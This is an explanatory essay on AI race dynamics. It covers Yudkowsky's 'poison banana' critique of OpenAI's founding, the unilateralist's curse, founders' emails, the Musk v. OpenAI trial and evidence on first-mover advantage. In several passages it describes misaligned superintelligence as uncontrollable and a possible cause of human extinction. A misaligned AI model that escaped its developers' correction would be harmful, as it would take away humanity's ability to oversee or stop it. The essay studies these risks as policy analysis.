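# The "Poison Banana" Problem: Why Builders Race to Be First with a Dangerous Technology, and What the Race Does to Safety

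## What the "poison banana" means and where the phrase comes from

The "poison banana" is an informal name for a prize that rivals compete for even though it may harm the winner and everyone else. Monkeys fight over who gets a banana, and none of them asks whether it is safe to eat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, used it in 2021 about the founding of the AI company OpenAI. It applies more generally when several groups are building a technology that may be disastrous. Being first looks valuable, so each group hurries, although making the technology safe takes time.

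### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. *Artificially incautious* (2026), an article on the AI companies' neglect of safety, says AGI could replace more or less anyone who works at a desk. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. People in the field often discuss the two together, because AI systems that did AI research as well as human researchers could help build better systems, which could then help build even better ones. A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its day.

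Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned weak system is a nuisance that its developer can correct. A misaligned superintelligence might be impossible for anyone to correct, which makes it a shared hazard, a disaster that strikes everyone, whoever caused it. TIME counts Yudkowsky among the founders of alignment research. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), opens with a one-sentence letter from early 2023 in which hundreds of AI scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both signed it.

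Safety work takes time. After training a new model, a laboratory has to test it for dangerous abilities, find the causes of any misbehavior, retrain it and repeat the tests. The laboratory earns nothing from the model in the meantime, and the work takes engineers and computer chips away from the next model. Nobody can say how long alignment research will take.

Some safety work also makes a model a better product. In 2022 OpenAI used training on human feedback at large scale, which improved both the safety of its models and their ability to follow instructions, according to *Timeline of OpenAI*, an online chronology. The conflict with speed comes from other safety work, the tests and research whose most useful result might be a decision to wait.

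### Yudkowsky's thread on OpenAI

Yudkowsky made the remark in a Twitter thread about the social standing of billionaires, criticizing Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. He wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that everything else its founders had done with their lives was "a rounding error" by comparison. He said there had been a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people concerned with advanced AI before the launch, and that Musk destroyed it by making the issue about which monkey got the poison banana.

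OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of more than $1 billion. It promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity and to make it widely accessible. The leading laboratory at the time was Google's DeepMind. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a blog post with much the same complaint as Yudkowsky's, describes DeepMind as the one existing effort from which people expected superhuman intelligence, if they expected it from anyone.

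The founders' letters support Yudkowsky on one point. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email in its compilation of correspondence released by OpenAI and in the lawsuit between the two men. In three sentences, Altman moves from whether anyone should build AI to who should build it, on the assumption that nobody can stop it.

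OpenAI's founders thought the banana might well be poisonous and said so in public. Musk had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that November he proposed bylaws requiring the new organisation's board to approve the release of any technology that could endanger humanity. They reached for the banana because they expected somebody else to take it if they didn't. Yudkowsky's complaint therefore holds as a criticism of their priorities, but not as a charge of ignorance.

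The image also leaves out a good reason to care who holds the technology. The banana is just as poisonous whichever monkey picks it up, but one builder may be more careful than another. In an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Musk traced OpenAI's existence to late-night conversations about AI safety with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. A reader commenting under *OpenAI Email Archives* concluded that Musk backed the project because he was afraid of Page being in charge of a successful AGI effort. If Musk judged Page correctly, the safety of AGI depended partly on who built it.

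Within two years the founders were fighting over control. According to OpenAI, which published its side of the dispute in response to Musk's legal filings, Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive in autumn 2017. The others refused because this would give one man unilateral control of the organisation and its technology. Both sides assumed that a person could control the technology, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. They write that many founders of AI companies thought the main danger was the wrong people "having" superintelligence, and they deliberately put the verb in quotation marks. In their view, anyone who built a superintelligence would be killed by it, along with everyone else.

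It is uncertain how much cooperation there was to destroy. Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who worry about AI, claimed that an AI race was the one thing "everyone was trying to avoid in the early 2010s", and a reader promptly disputed it. People who followed these events also disagree about whether OpenAI's founding caused the race or only made it start sooner.

### Three claims inside the image

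The image combines three claims about how builders of a dangerous technology behave, and each could be true even if the others were false.

*The prize is visible and looks exclusive.* Monkeys fight over a banana because all of them can see it and only one can have it. For AI, the corresponding claim is that builders know what they are racing towards and believe that whoever gets there first will keep most of the benefit. Both parts are open to doubt. AGI has no agreed finish line, and a laboratory that arrives six months late may be able to sell much the same product. But builders act on what they believe, so one who wrongly thinks the runner-up gets nothing will hurry just as much as one who is right. Testing the claim therefore takes evidence about both what leaders in a technology have managed to keep and what builders think they would lose by coming second.

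*The harm is uncertain and shared.* The monkeys wouldn't fight over a banana they all knew was deadly, and a fight over one they all knew was wholesome would be an ordinary fight. AI builders are somewhere between these cases, and their estimates of the danger differ widely. According to TIME, Yudkowsky has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could, and likely will, kill all of humanity. Altman has granted that there are frightening parts and potential downsides, "but the upside of this is unbelievable".

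The danger is shared more widely among laboratories than among the monkeys in the metaphor. A monkey that loses the fight goes hungry but lives, while a laboratory that stands aside would still be harmed by a disaster a rival caused. This applies only to failures large enough to reach well beyond the company and its customers. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, for example, harms that company's customers, and its rivals may even profit.

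*Attention to who wins crowds out attention to whether winning is safe.* If this means only that people in a race forget about safety, it is false of OpenAI's founders in 2015, who discussed both questions. A testable version is that when a rival draws closer, a builder spends less time, money or staff on safety than it otherwise would, or releases a product sooner than its own safety researchers advise. Some readers who debated Yudkowsky's thread in 2021 pressed for something like this, asking which concrete precautions anyone had skipped because of OpenAI. Others replied that OpenAI had made restraint harder by adding a second leading laboratory to coordinate and by publishing methods that drew in more competitors, but nobody could point to a measurement. *Artificially incautious* makes the strong claim about the present-day companies, that their all-or-nothing race leaves them no time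 for safety, and remarks on how odd it is for inventors to fear their own invention and still press ahead with it.

Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the image is misleading because it treats the danger as fixed. A banana is either poisonous or not, and a monkey can only eat it or leave it. But the danger of an AI system depends partly on how its builders work, and they can lower it by taking more time and care. Their choice is therefore how fast to go, rather than whether to build at all. This is why theorists who model such races assume that builders must give up speed to gain safety.

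### Patent races and arms races

Competition to be first is common, and most of it is harmless or even useful. Comparing this race with two better-known kinds makes it easier to see what is unusual about it.

In a patent race, two drug companies look for the same compound, and the first to file gets the exclusive right to sell it. The other company has wasted its research budget but is otherwise no worse off than before. Patients get the drug whichever company wins, and they get it sooner because the companies raced.

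In an arms race, coming second is itself dangerous, because each side builds weapons to use against the other or to threaten it. A state that falls behind may lose a war or have to give way in a dispute. But its own missiles mostly endanger others, so it can protect itself to some extent by catching up, and two states with equal arsenals may both decide not to attack.

A poison banana may harm its maker. Winning the race doesn't protect the maker, and neither does catching up, because a second laboratory with its own unsafe superintelligence adds a second chance of disaster. Hurrying brought patients their drug sooner, but here it makes an accident more likely, and the accident also harms people who never took part in the race.

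Real AI development has elements of all three. The companies compete for customers, as drug companies do. Governments see a contest for power, with some reason. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a review of a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that even for someone who sees no risk to humanity's survival, the approach of superintelligence is "an existential threat to the power of everyone not developing it". That threat is a reason to join an arms race even if alignment turns out to be easy.

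How far the third comparison applies depends on how hard alignment is. People who expect it to be solved along the way will see a patent race or an arms race and want the right side to win, while those who share Yudkowsky's expectations will see no right side, because they think no winner would survive. Most of the disagreement over the phrase is about the difficulty of alignment, and the two sides can agree about everything else, including the facts of 2015.

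Policy proposals often draw on more than one of these pictures. In *Import AI 468*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) passes on a list of ideas for governing AI systems that carry out AI research. One idea is to extend the American lead so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. Another is to keep open the possibility of international cooperation on those risks. The first idea improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work.

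### What researchers call it

"Poison banana" is a phrase from social media, and few people outside the online circles that read Yudkowsky would recognise it. Researchers write about technology races or race dynamics. In a race dynamic, each builder speeds up or cuts safety work because rivals might get there first. The *'AI safety' tag* on gwern.net lists a 2024 example by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, and Clark uses the term "AI racing". These terms are broader than "poison banana", which applies only to races whose prize may destroy the winner. A race dynamic can also arise when the worst outcome is a faulty product and a lawsuit.

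## Who enters the race, and why

Many people who could work on a dangerous technology decide not to, so those who do build it are an unusual group. Some join because they misjudge the risk. When many people assess the same risk separately, those who happen to underestimate it go ahead. Others see the risk but go ahead because they expect a less careful rival to build the technology if they don't. OpenAI's founders gave that reason in 2015, and other founders later saw OpenAI as the rival they had to beat.

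### The unilateralist's curse

When any member of a group can act without the others' consent, the group will do harmful things too often, even if every member means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the particles, lowering the temperature for all twenty.

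The idea comes from auction theory. If bidders separately guess what an item is worth, the highest guess wins and is probably too high. Armstrong (2016) remarks in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner paid too much. Unlike a bidder who overpays and loses only his own money, a nation that wrongly cools the planet affects everyone.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a harmful project has a true value of −1, where zero means neither good nor bad. Nobody knows the true value. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. This requires an error larger than +1, which has a probability of about 16%, so a single actor starts the harmful project about one time in six.

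With five actors, the project stays unbuilt only if all five hold back. Each holds back with probability 0.84, so all five do with probability 0.84 to the fifth power, or 0.42. That leaves a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten actors the chance is 82%. In general

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where P is the chance that somebody goes ahead, V is the project's true value, N is the number of actors and F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x.

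Only the highest estimate affects what happens, and the highest of ten will typically be about half a point above zero. This is true even though the actors don't get worse at judging as their number grows, and the average of ten estimates is usually closer to the truth than a single estimate.

The curse is weaker for plainly terrible projects. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead drops from 82% to about 21%, and at −3 it is close to 1%. The chance depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of opinion, so someone may still go ahead with a very harmful project if people disagree about it widely enough, as they do about AI.

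The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement, since any one party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would release only if all things wept for him. One giantess did not, so he stayed there. If a pause in AI development needs every laboratory to take part, the laboratory least in favor can block it.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the actors make independent errors and don't consult each other. But AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same few companies, so their errors are partly shared, and each additional laboratory adds less risk than the formula implies. If everyone made exactly the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many actors there were. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that every actor cares only about the common good. Dropping that assumption increases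 the risk, because a builder who expects to keep the profits while others share the damage may go ahead with a project that it correctly judges to be harmful.

A further assumption is that the project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out. This was true of the rabbits that the grazier Thomas Austin brought to Australia in 1859 for "a spot of hunting", which would have bred just as fast if anyone else had released them. The founders of AI laboratories, however, think it matters a great deal who builds AGI.

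### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action.

One way to do this is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, which will remove some of the errors. But they may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

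An actor that can't consult anyone can discount its own estimate. Before going ahead, it supposes that its estimate is the highest and that everyone else has decided to hold back, and then works out what the project is probably worth in that case. Rational bidders lower their bids for the same reason. In one calculation, projects vary in true value around zero, with the same spread as the errors in the actors' estimates. Two actors should then go ahead only if their estimates exceed 0.54, and four actors only if their estimates exceed 1. With four actors and a project worth −1, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance that someone mistakenly goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. With the higher threshold, there is still a 94% chance that someone builds a project worth +1.

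Alternatively, the actors can keep their own opinions but stop deciding individually. The slogan for this approach is "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, cuts the risk for five actors from 58% to 16%, the same as for a single judge. A majority vote cuts it to about 3%, since at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake.

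In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the work.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among today's frontier laboratories would exclude anyone who declined to start a laboratory because of the danger.

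### Is acting alone really so bad?

Critics of the principle appeal to history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to the same documents presumably thought he shouldn't, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, emphasizes the paper's admission that past experience doesn't clearly favour the principle.

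Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did damage. They add that scholars in past centuries were perhaps far too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone may have done some good by offsetting this. They suspect the bias does less good now, when scientists win prizes for being first. The historical record is also a limited guide to AI because it contains only disasters that people survived to write about, so it can't show how often acting alone leads to one that nobody survives.

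*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the more technical objection that people treat the curse as a flaw in collective action that would affect any agents, when it affects only those who take their own estimates at face value. This is correct, and it follows from the original paper's calculation of how far agents should discount their estimates. But that paper questions whether real people can do this calculation, since they would need some idea of how many others are in the same position and how wrong each is likely to be.

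### "Someone will build it anyway"

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so an enormously powerful explosion might be possible. He thought this a threat to mankind and vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

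Rotblat could change his mind without thinking any better of the bomb because he no longer saw a world without it as an option. Before the war he had compared a world with the bomb to a world without it, but once the war began he was comparing an Allied bomb with a German one.

The same reasoning can bring in a builder who thinks AGI is more likely to do harm than good. The builder has to believe that somebody else will succeed, that this rival would do it less safely, and that one more competitor won't make everyone hurry enough to cancel the gain. Any of these beliefs can be wrong, and even if they are all right, a careful leader may not make the outcome safer. If many people make these estimates separately, those who join will tend to be the ones who most overrate the rival's progress or their own carefulness. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the mistake is about the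 competition instead of the technology.

A race differs from the sulfate example, where once one nation decides to act, a second nation that wants a cooler planet has no need to. A builder that enters a race gives everyone who distrusts it a new reason to enter too, so each founder who acts on the belief that somebody else will build AGI makes that belief more accurate.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

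Demis Hassabis and two colleagues started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. They had no leading AGI laboratory to catch up with, so the first founders who feared an earlier laboratory came after them.

In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he hoped someone other than Google would get to AI first, and asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk answered within two hours that it was "probably worth a conversation". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that a month later Altman had a plan "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. When it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

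The founders did consult some people first. Months before the launch, Altman hosted a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to discuss starting the organisation. The guests included Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who became co-founders, and Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, three researchers interested in AI safety. The guest list includes nobody from Yudkowsky's institute. Consulting people who might join you does little to counter the curse, because they are likely to share your errors.

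Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning, rather than any one company. But on the day it launched, OpenAI was already competing with DeepMind for staff. That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In the afternoon Musk told the new staff that larger organisations badly outgunned them, but that with the right people OpenAI would prevail.

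In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" without the best people. Three days later, Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails, an online archive of tech industry correspondence.

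Musk also put the chance that DeepMind would create a "deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and added that in his experience "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". When the danger comes partly from the race itself, this rule, which is sensible for a car company, will lead a founder to join races he should stay out of and to run faster once he is in them.

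### A co-founder becomes the danger

The founders soon worried about China as well as Google. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit to, at some unknown date, a government project. Sutskever had given safety as a reason to lead earlier that month, when he wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

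That September, during the dispute over who would control the planned for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposed terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. They shared his concern that "Demis could create an AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. OpenAI published the letter in 2024 in response to his lawsuit.

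The letter shows a weakness in the idea that someone trustworthy should build the technology first. Musk helped start OpenAI because he distrusted the people in charge at Google, and within two years his partners distrusted him for much the same reason. They knew him well and shared his aims, so a stranger at a rival laboratory would have had even less reason to trust him.

Four months later Musk told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that either OpenAI or Tesla's AI work had to expand enormously. Brockman replied with a plan to grow from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. His email also contains the correspondence's clearest warning about racing: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". He also believed that OpenAI alone was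 on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Nobody had solved it by 2021, and nobody has since, so he seems to have overrated his own side's care.

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December, he estimated that OpenAI had zero chance of staying relevant next to Google without a dramatic change in its resources.

### Anthropic and xAI

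Dario Amodei, one of the guests at the Menlo Park dinner, later helped lead OpenAI's work on large language models. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about the company, he reasoned that because larger models might be more dangerous, OpenAI should scale them up as fast as possible but not release them immediately. A longer lead would give it time to make the models safe. For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Some colleagues argued that a more gradual approach would be more scientific and more predictable.

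In 2021 Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its executives and started Anthropic. They said they wanted to put safety first. This described their own conduct and was less explicit than Altman's remark about Google, but it invited comparison with OpenAI. At OpenAI, Amodei had argued for keeping a lead over less careful laboratories. The founders brought that argument to Anthropic, and OpenAI became one of the laboratories to stay ahead of.

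Musk started xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in March 2023. It competes with OpenAI, which he had helped to create. According to Fortune (2023), he had wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google's dominance in AI, and later complained about what the one-time non-profit had become.

| Laboratory | Founded | Earlier laboratory that its founders distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | None of comparable standing |
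| OpenAI | 2015 | DeepMind, part of Google |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI, which its founders had left |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded |

Money was a motive alongside fear of a rival. OpenAI's founders negotiated hard over equity, and Brockman and Sutskever admitted in their letter to Musk that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. A founder can sincerely believe a rival is dangerous and also want to be rich. Both are reasons to build, so it is hard to tell from his actions which one motivated him.

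### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit brought some of these motives before a jury in Oakland, California, in a trial that opened on 28 April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning to moneymaking.

*AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes evidence the jury heard that was unflattering to nearly everyone. Weeks after Brockman wrote to his co-founders about their "fiduciary duty" to humanity, he wrote in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Altman testified that Musk had felt he needed "total control" of any for-profit company and had speculated about passing it on to his children. Musk said "partly" when a lawyer pressed him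 on whether xAI had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which is a way of copying a competitor's abilities.

OpenAI's lawyers defended its restructuring as necessary to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Testimony often touched on AI safety, as the Center for AI Safety notes. But when Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called a break and, with the jury out of the room, instructed him "not to talk about extinction again".

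On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose, because they found that Musk had brought his claims too late. He said he would appeal, but Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, reports that as of 10 August 2026 he had not filed a notice of appeal. The court had also not entered the separate final judgment he wanted so that he could appeal at once.

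In the parts of the case that continue, Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out competitors, for example by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding those competitors. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

### Did OpenAI's founding cause the race?

Yudkowsky charged that OpenAI's launch destroyed cooperation that was beginning to form, and with it much of humanity's chance of survival. Assessing that charge requires guessing what would have happened without OpenAI.

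The simplest argument against OpenAI is that it created a second leading laboratory, and two are harder to coordinate than one because each has to trust the other to slow down. Defenders reply that more laboratories would have appeared before AGI came close anyway. The emails offer some support for both sides. DeepMind's counteroffers show that OpenAI intensified the contest for staff from its first day. But Brockman's notes on salaries from February 2016 show that OpenAI hadn't started that contest, since wealthier companies were already bidding for the same people. Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and Apple was offering $550,000 in cash.

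Critics also blame OpenAI for encouraging a norm of openness. It began by promising to share its research, and they fear that the expectation of openness will make it harder for any laboratory to keep dangerous results to itself. The founders had private reservations almost from the start. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as AGI approached and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruiting, and Musk agreed.

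Some people defend openness as a way to slow a race. A laboratory that can see its rivals' work, and knows that a pause would leave it at most a few months behind, can risk pausing to work on alignment. Nuclear arms treaties rely on inspections for a similar reason. But this argument only supports laboratories showing their work to each other, which they could do without publishing it for every potential entrant.

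The most serious part of the charge concerns scaling. In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other OpenAI researchers, at least four of whom later helped found Anthropic, published a paper on "scaling laws". It showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After GPT-3 demonstrated the method on a large scale, anyone with enough money could follow it.

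Hao's account of what followed is the best evidence that OpenAI sped things up. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, and after GPT-3 the head of Google's research division urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders held back until OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed them. Meta's leaders also turned down researchers who asked for the resources. Chinese companies and investors began to spend heavily only after ChatGPT showed they could earn the money back. Several of the world's richest companies knew the method and waited years to use it in earnest.

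Defenders of OpenAI say that another lab would eventually have done what it did, and that DeepMind had already intensified the competition in 2016 with AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. They also argue that it may have been lucky that a relatively poor lab discovered scaling, because DeepMind, with Google's money, might have gone from that discovery to AGI faster. Without OpenAI and DeepMind, they add, companies with no interest in safety might have led the field. None of this contradicts Hao's sequence of events, which suggests that OpenAI made the race happen sooner. Nobody knows how much sooner, but one critic guesses at least a few years.

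There is less evidence for the cooperation that Yudkowsky mourned. In the debate over his thread, nobody named an agreement, or even a negotiation, that OpenAI's launch had ended. Skeptics doubted that there was much cooperation to lose, since governments struggle to cooperate even on carbon emissions and vaccines, and an advantage in AI looks more tempting. The Menlo Park dinner also counts against him, because a cooperative effort to restrain AI would have depended on the sort of people Amodei, Olah and Christiano were, and all three went on to work at OpenAI.

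So "caused" is too strong, and "brought forward" is probably right. The difference matters little to Yudkowsky, because he thinks that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that starting the race a few years earlier leaves people that much less time to find out.

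## What being first is worth

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all acted as if coming second would be a serious loss. Whether it would be depends on what the winner gets and for how long. A laboratory that reaches AGI first may gain customers, a strong market position, and credit that helps it recruit talented people. The largest possible prize is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Researchers have measured what being first is worth in markets and in science, mostly outside AI. Nobody has yet won a decisive strategic advantage with AI, so the case for expecting one rests on argument.

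### Market position

An early lead in a market can last for several reasons. Customers who have tried the first product know it works and may not want to risk another. They may also find it expensive to switch, or judge every later product by how much it resembles the first. The first company also has more time to cut its costs and can sign up scarce suppliers before competitors arrive. These gains are a first-mover advantage if they come from arriving first rather than from being better.

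For a long time the evidence seemed to show that this advantage was large. In PIMS, a database that many business researchers used, pioneers held 29% of their markets on average, and almost half led them. In 1983 the trade magazine Advertising Age looked up 25 brands that had led their categories in 1923 and found 19 still in first place.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that such figures overstated how well pioneers did. The main databases covered only businesses that still existed, so the averages left out pioneers that had failed. The databases also relied on companies to report their own history. In PIMS, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers, including several competitors in the same market. Employees of a dominant company may sincerely believe it was first.

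To get around this, Golder and Tellis looked at what people wrote when each market was new. They drew on 450 magazine articles and 125 books about 50 kinds of product, from sewing machines to video games. One 1960s magazine article called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", a description that a modern reader would probably take to mean McDonald's. They counted a company as the pioneer only if it was the first to sell the product, and counted that pioneer as a failure if its brand had since disappeared from the market.

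The pioneer could be identified in 36 of the markets, and 47% of these pioneers had failed. The average pioneer held 10% of its market if failures count as zero, and 19% if only survivors count. Only four of the 36 still led their markets. Chux sold disposable diapers eleven years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers before Apple or IBM.

The companies that did well were the ones Golder and Tellis call early leaders, which had the largest market share when the market first began to grow quickly. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% of them failed, their average market share was 28%, and 53% still led their markets. Tellis told the Los Angeles Times in 1996 that rushing to be first wasn't necessarily important, and that success depended on seeing how big a market would become and being willing to invest in it.

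But the comparison with early leaders also has survivorship bias. A company can choose to enter a market late, but whether it becomes an early leader depends on its success, and the failure rates leave out latecomers that never led a market. So the study shows that pioneers often lose their lead, but not that a company would do better to wait. Golder and Tellis mention a fairer test, a study of Iowa newspapers from 1836 to 1976. In towns where newspapers succeeded, the first paper outlived the second. When the researcher included the markets that failed, first and second papers lasted equally long.

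The figures also measure market share, not profit. In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years and may have made plenty of money in that time. Golder and Tellis add that a small chance of lasting dominance can be worth a large gamble, which may be why companies still rush to be first.

Fast technological change seems to hurt pioneers. In the 36 markets, 67% of pioneers in durable goods, such as dishwashers and video recorders, failed, compared with 28% in goods that people use up, such as canned milk. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which also covers 36 product categories, reports that pioneers had lower shares and failed more often where later entrants benefited from newer technology. In its pace of change, AI looks more like video recorders,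 where Ampex sold first but lost its lead, than vegetable shortening, where Crisco sold first in 1911 and still led some eighty years later.

### Credit and talent

A laboratory that makes a discovery first gets the recognition and attracts good researchers, who make the next discovery more likely. OpenAI's founders took recruitment very seriously, and Sutskever gave it as a reason to publish. If nearly all the credit goes to the laboratory that comes first, one that keeps coming second will struggle to hire.

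The credit that goes to the winner is hard to measure, partly because scientists often abandon a project after a rival beats them, and an abandoned project leaves no trace in the published record. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the losing projects can be seen in structural biology, the field that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require structural biologists to upload a shape to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing it. The archive keeps the shape hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later.

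Sometimes two teams upload the same protein while both entries are still hidden. Neither has seen the other's result and both have essentially finished, so without the winner, the loser would have had the discovery to itself. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. The losing paper received 44% of the pair's total citations, whereas economists often model such races as winner-take-all, in which the loser gets nothing. Most of the loss came from journal editors, who prefer new results. Between papers in the same journal, the difference in citations was only 4%.

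Losing also had some effect on careers. Five years later, the losers were about 6% less likely to be uploading protein structures. Their later work received 20% fewer citations, and this gap was about twice as large for newcomers as for veterans.

Hill and Stein found that the winner received about 55% of the citations even when the two teams had similar reputations. They also found that it was very difficult to predict who would win from a team's experience or university. These findings suggest that winners don't get more citations just because they are better teams.

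Reputation mattered more than speed when one team was better known than the other. A well-known team that published before an obscure one got 65% of the citations, but an obscure team that published before a well-known one got only 46%. If credit works this way in AI, a famous laboratory can occasionally come second without losing much, and a newcomer will gain less than it hopes from coming first.

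Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect to happen if a rival beat them. The question was about an excellent project that loses to a paper in *Science* early in the review process. Most real races are less dramatic, so the table also gives results for the real races most similar to this hypothetical one.

| | All races | Most similar races | What scientists expected |
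|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that the losing paper is published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 21% | 14% | 59% |

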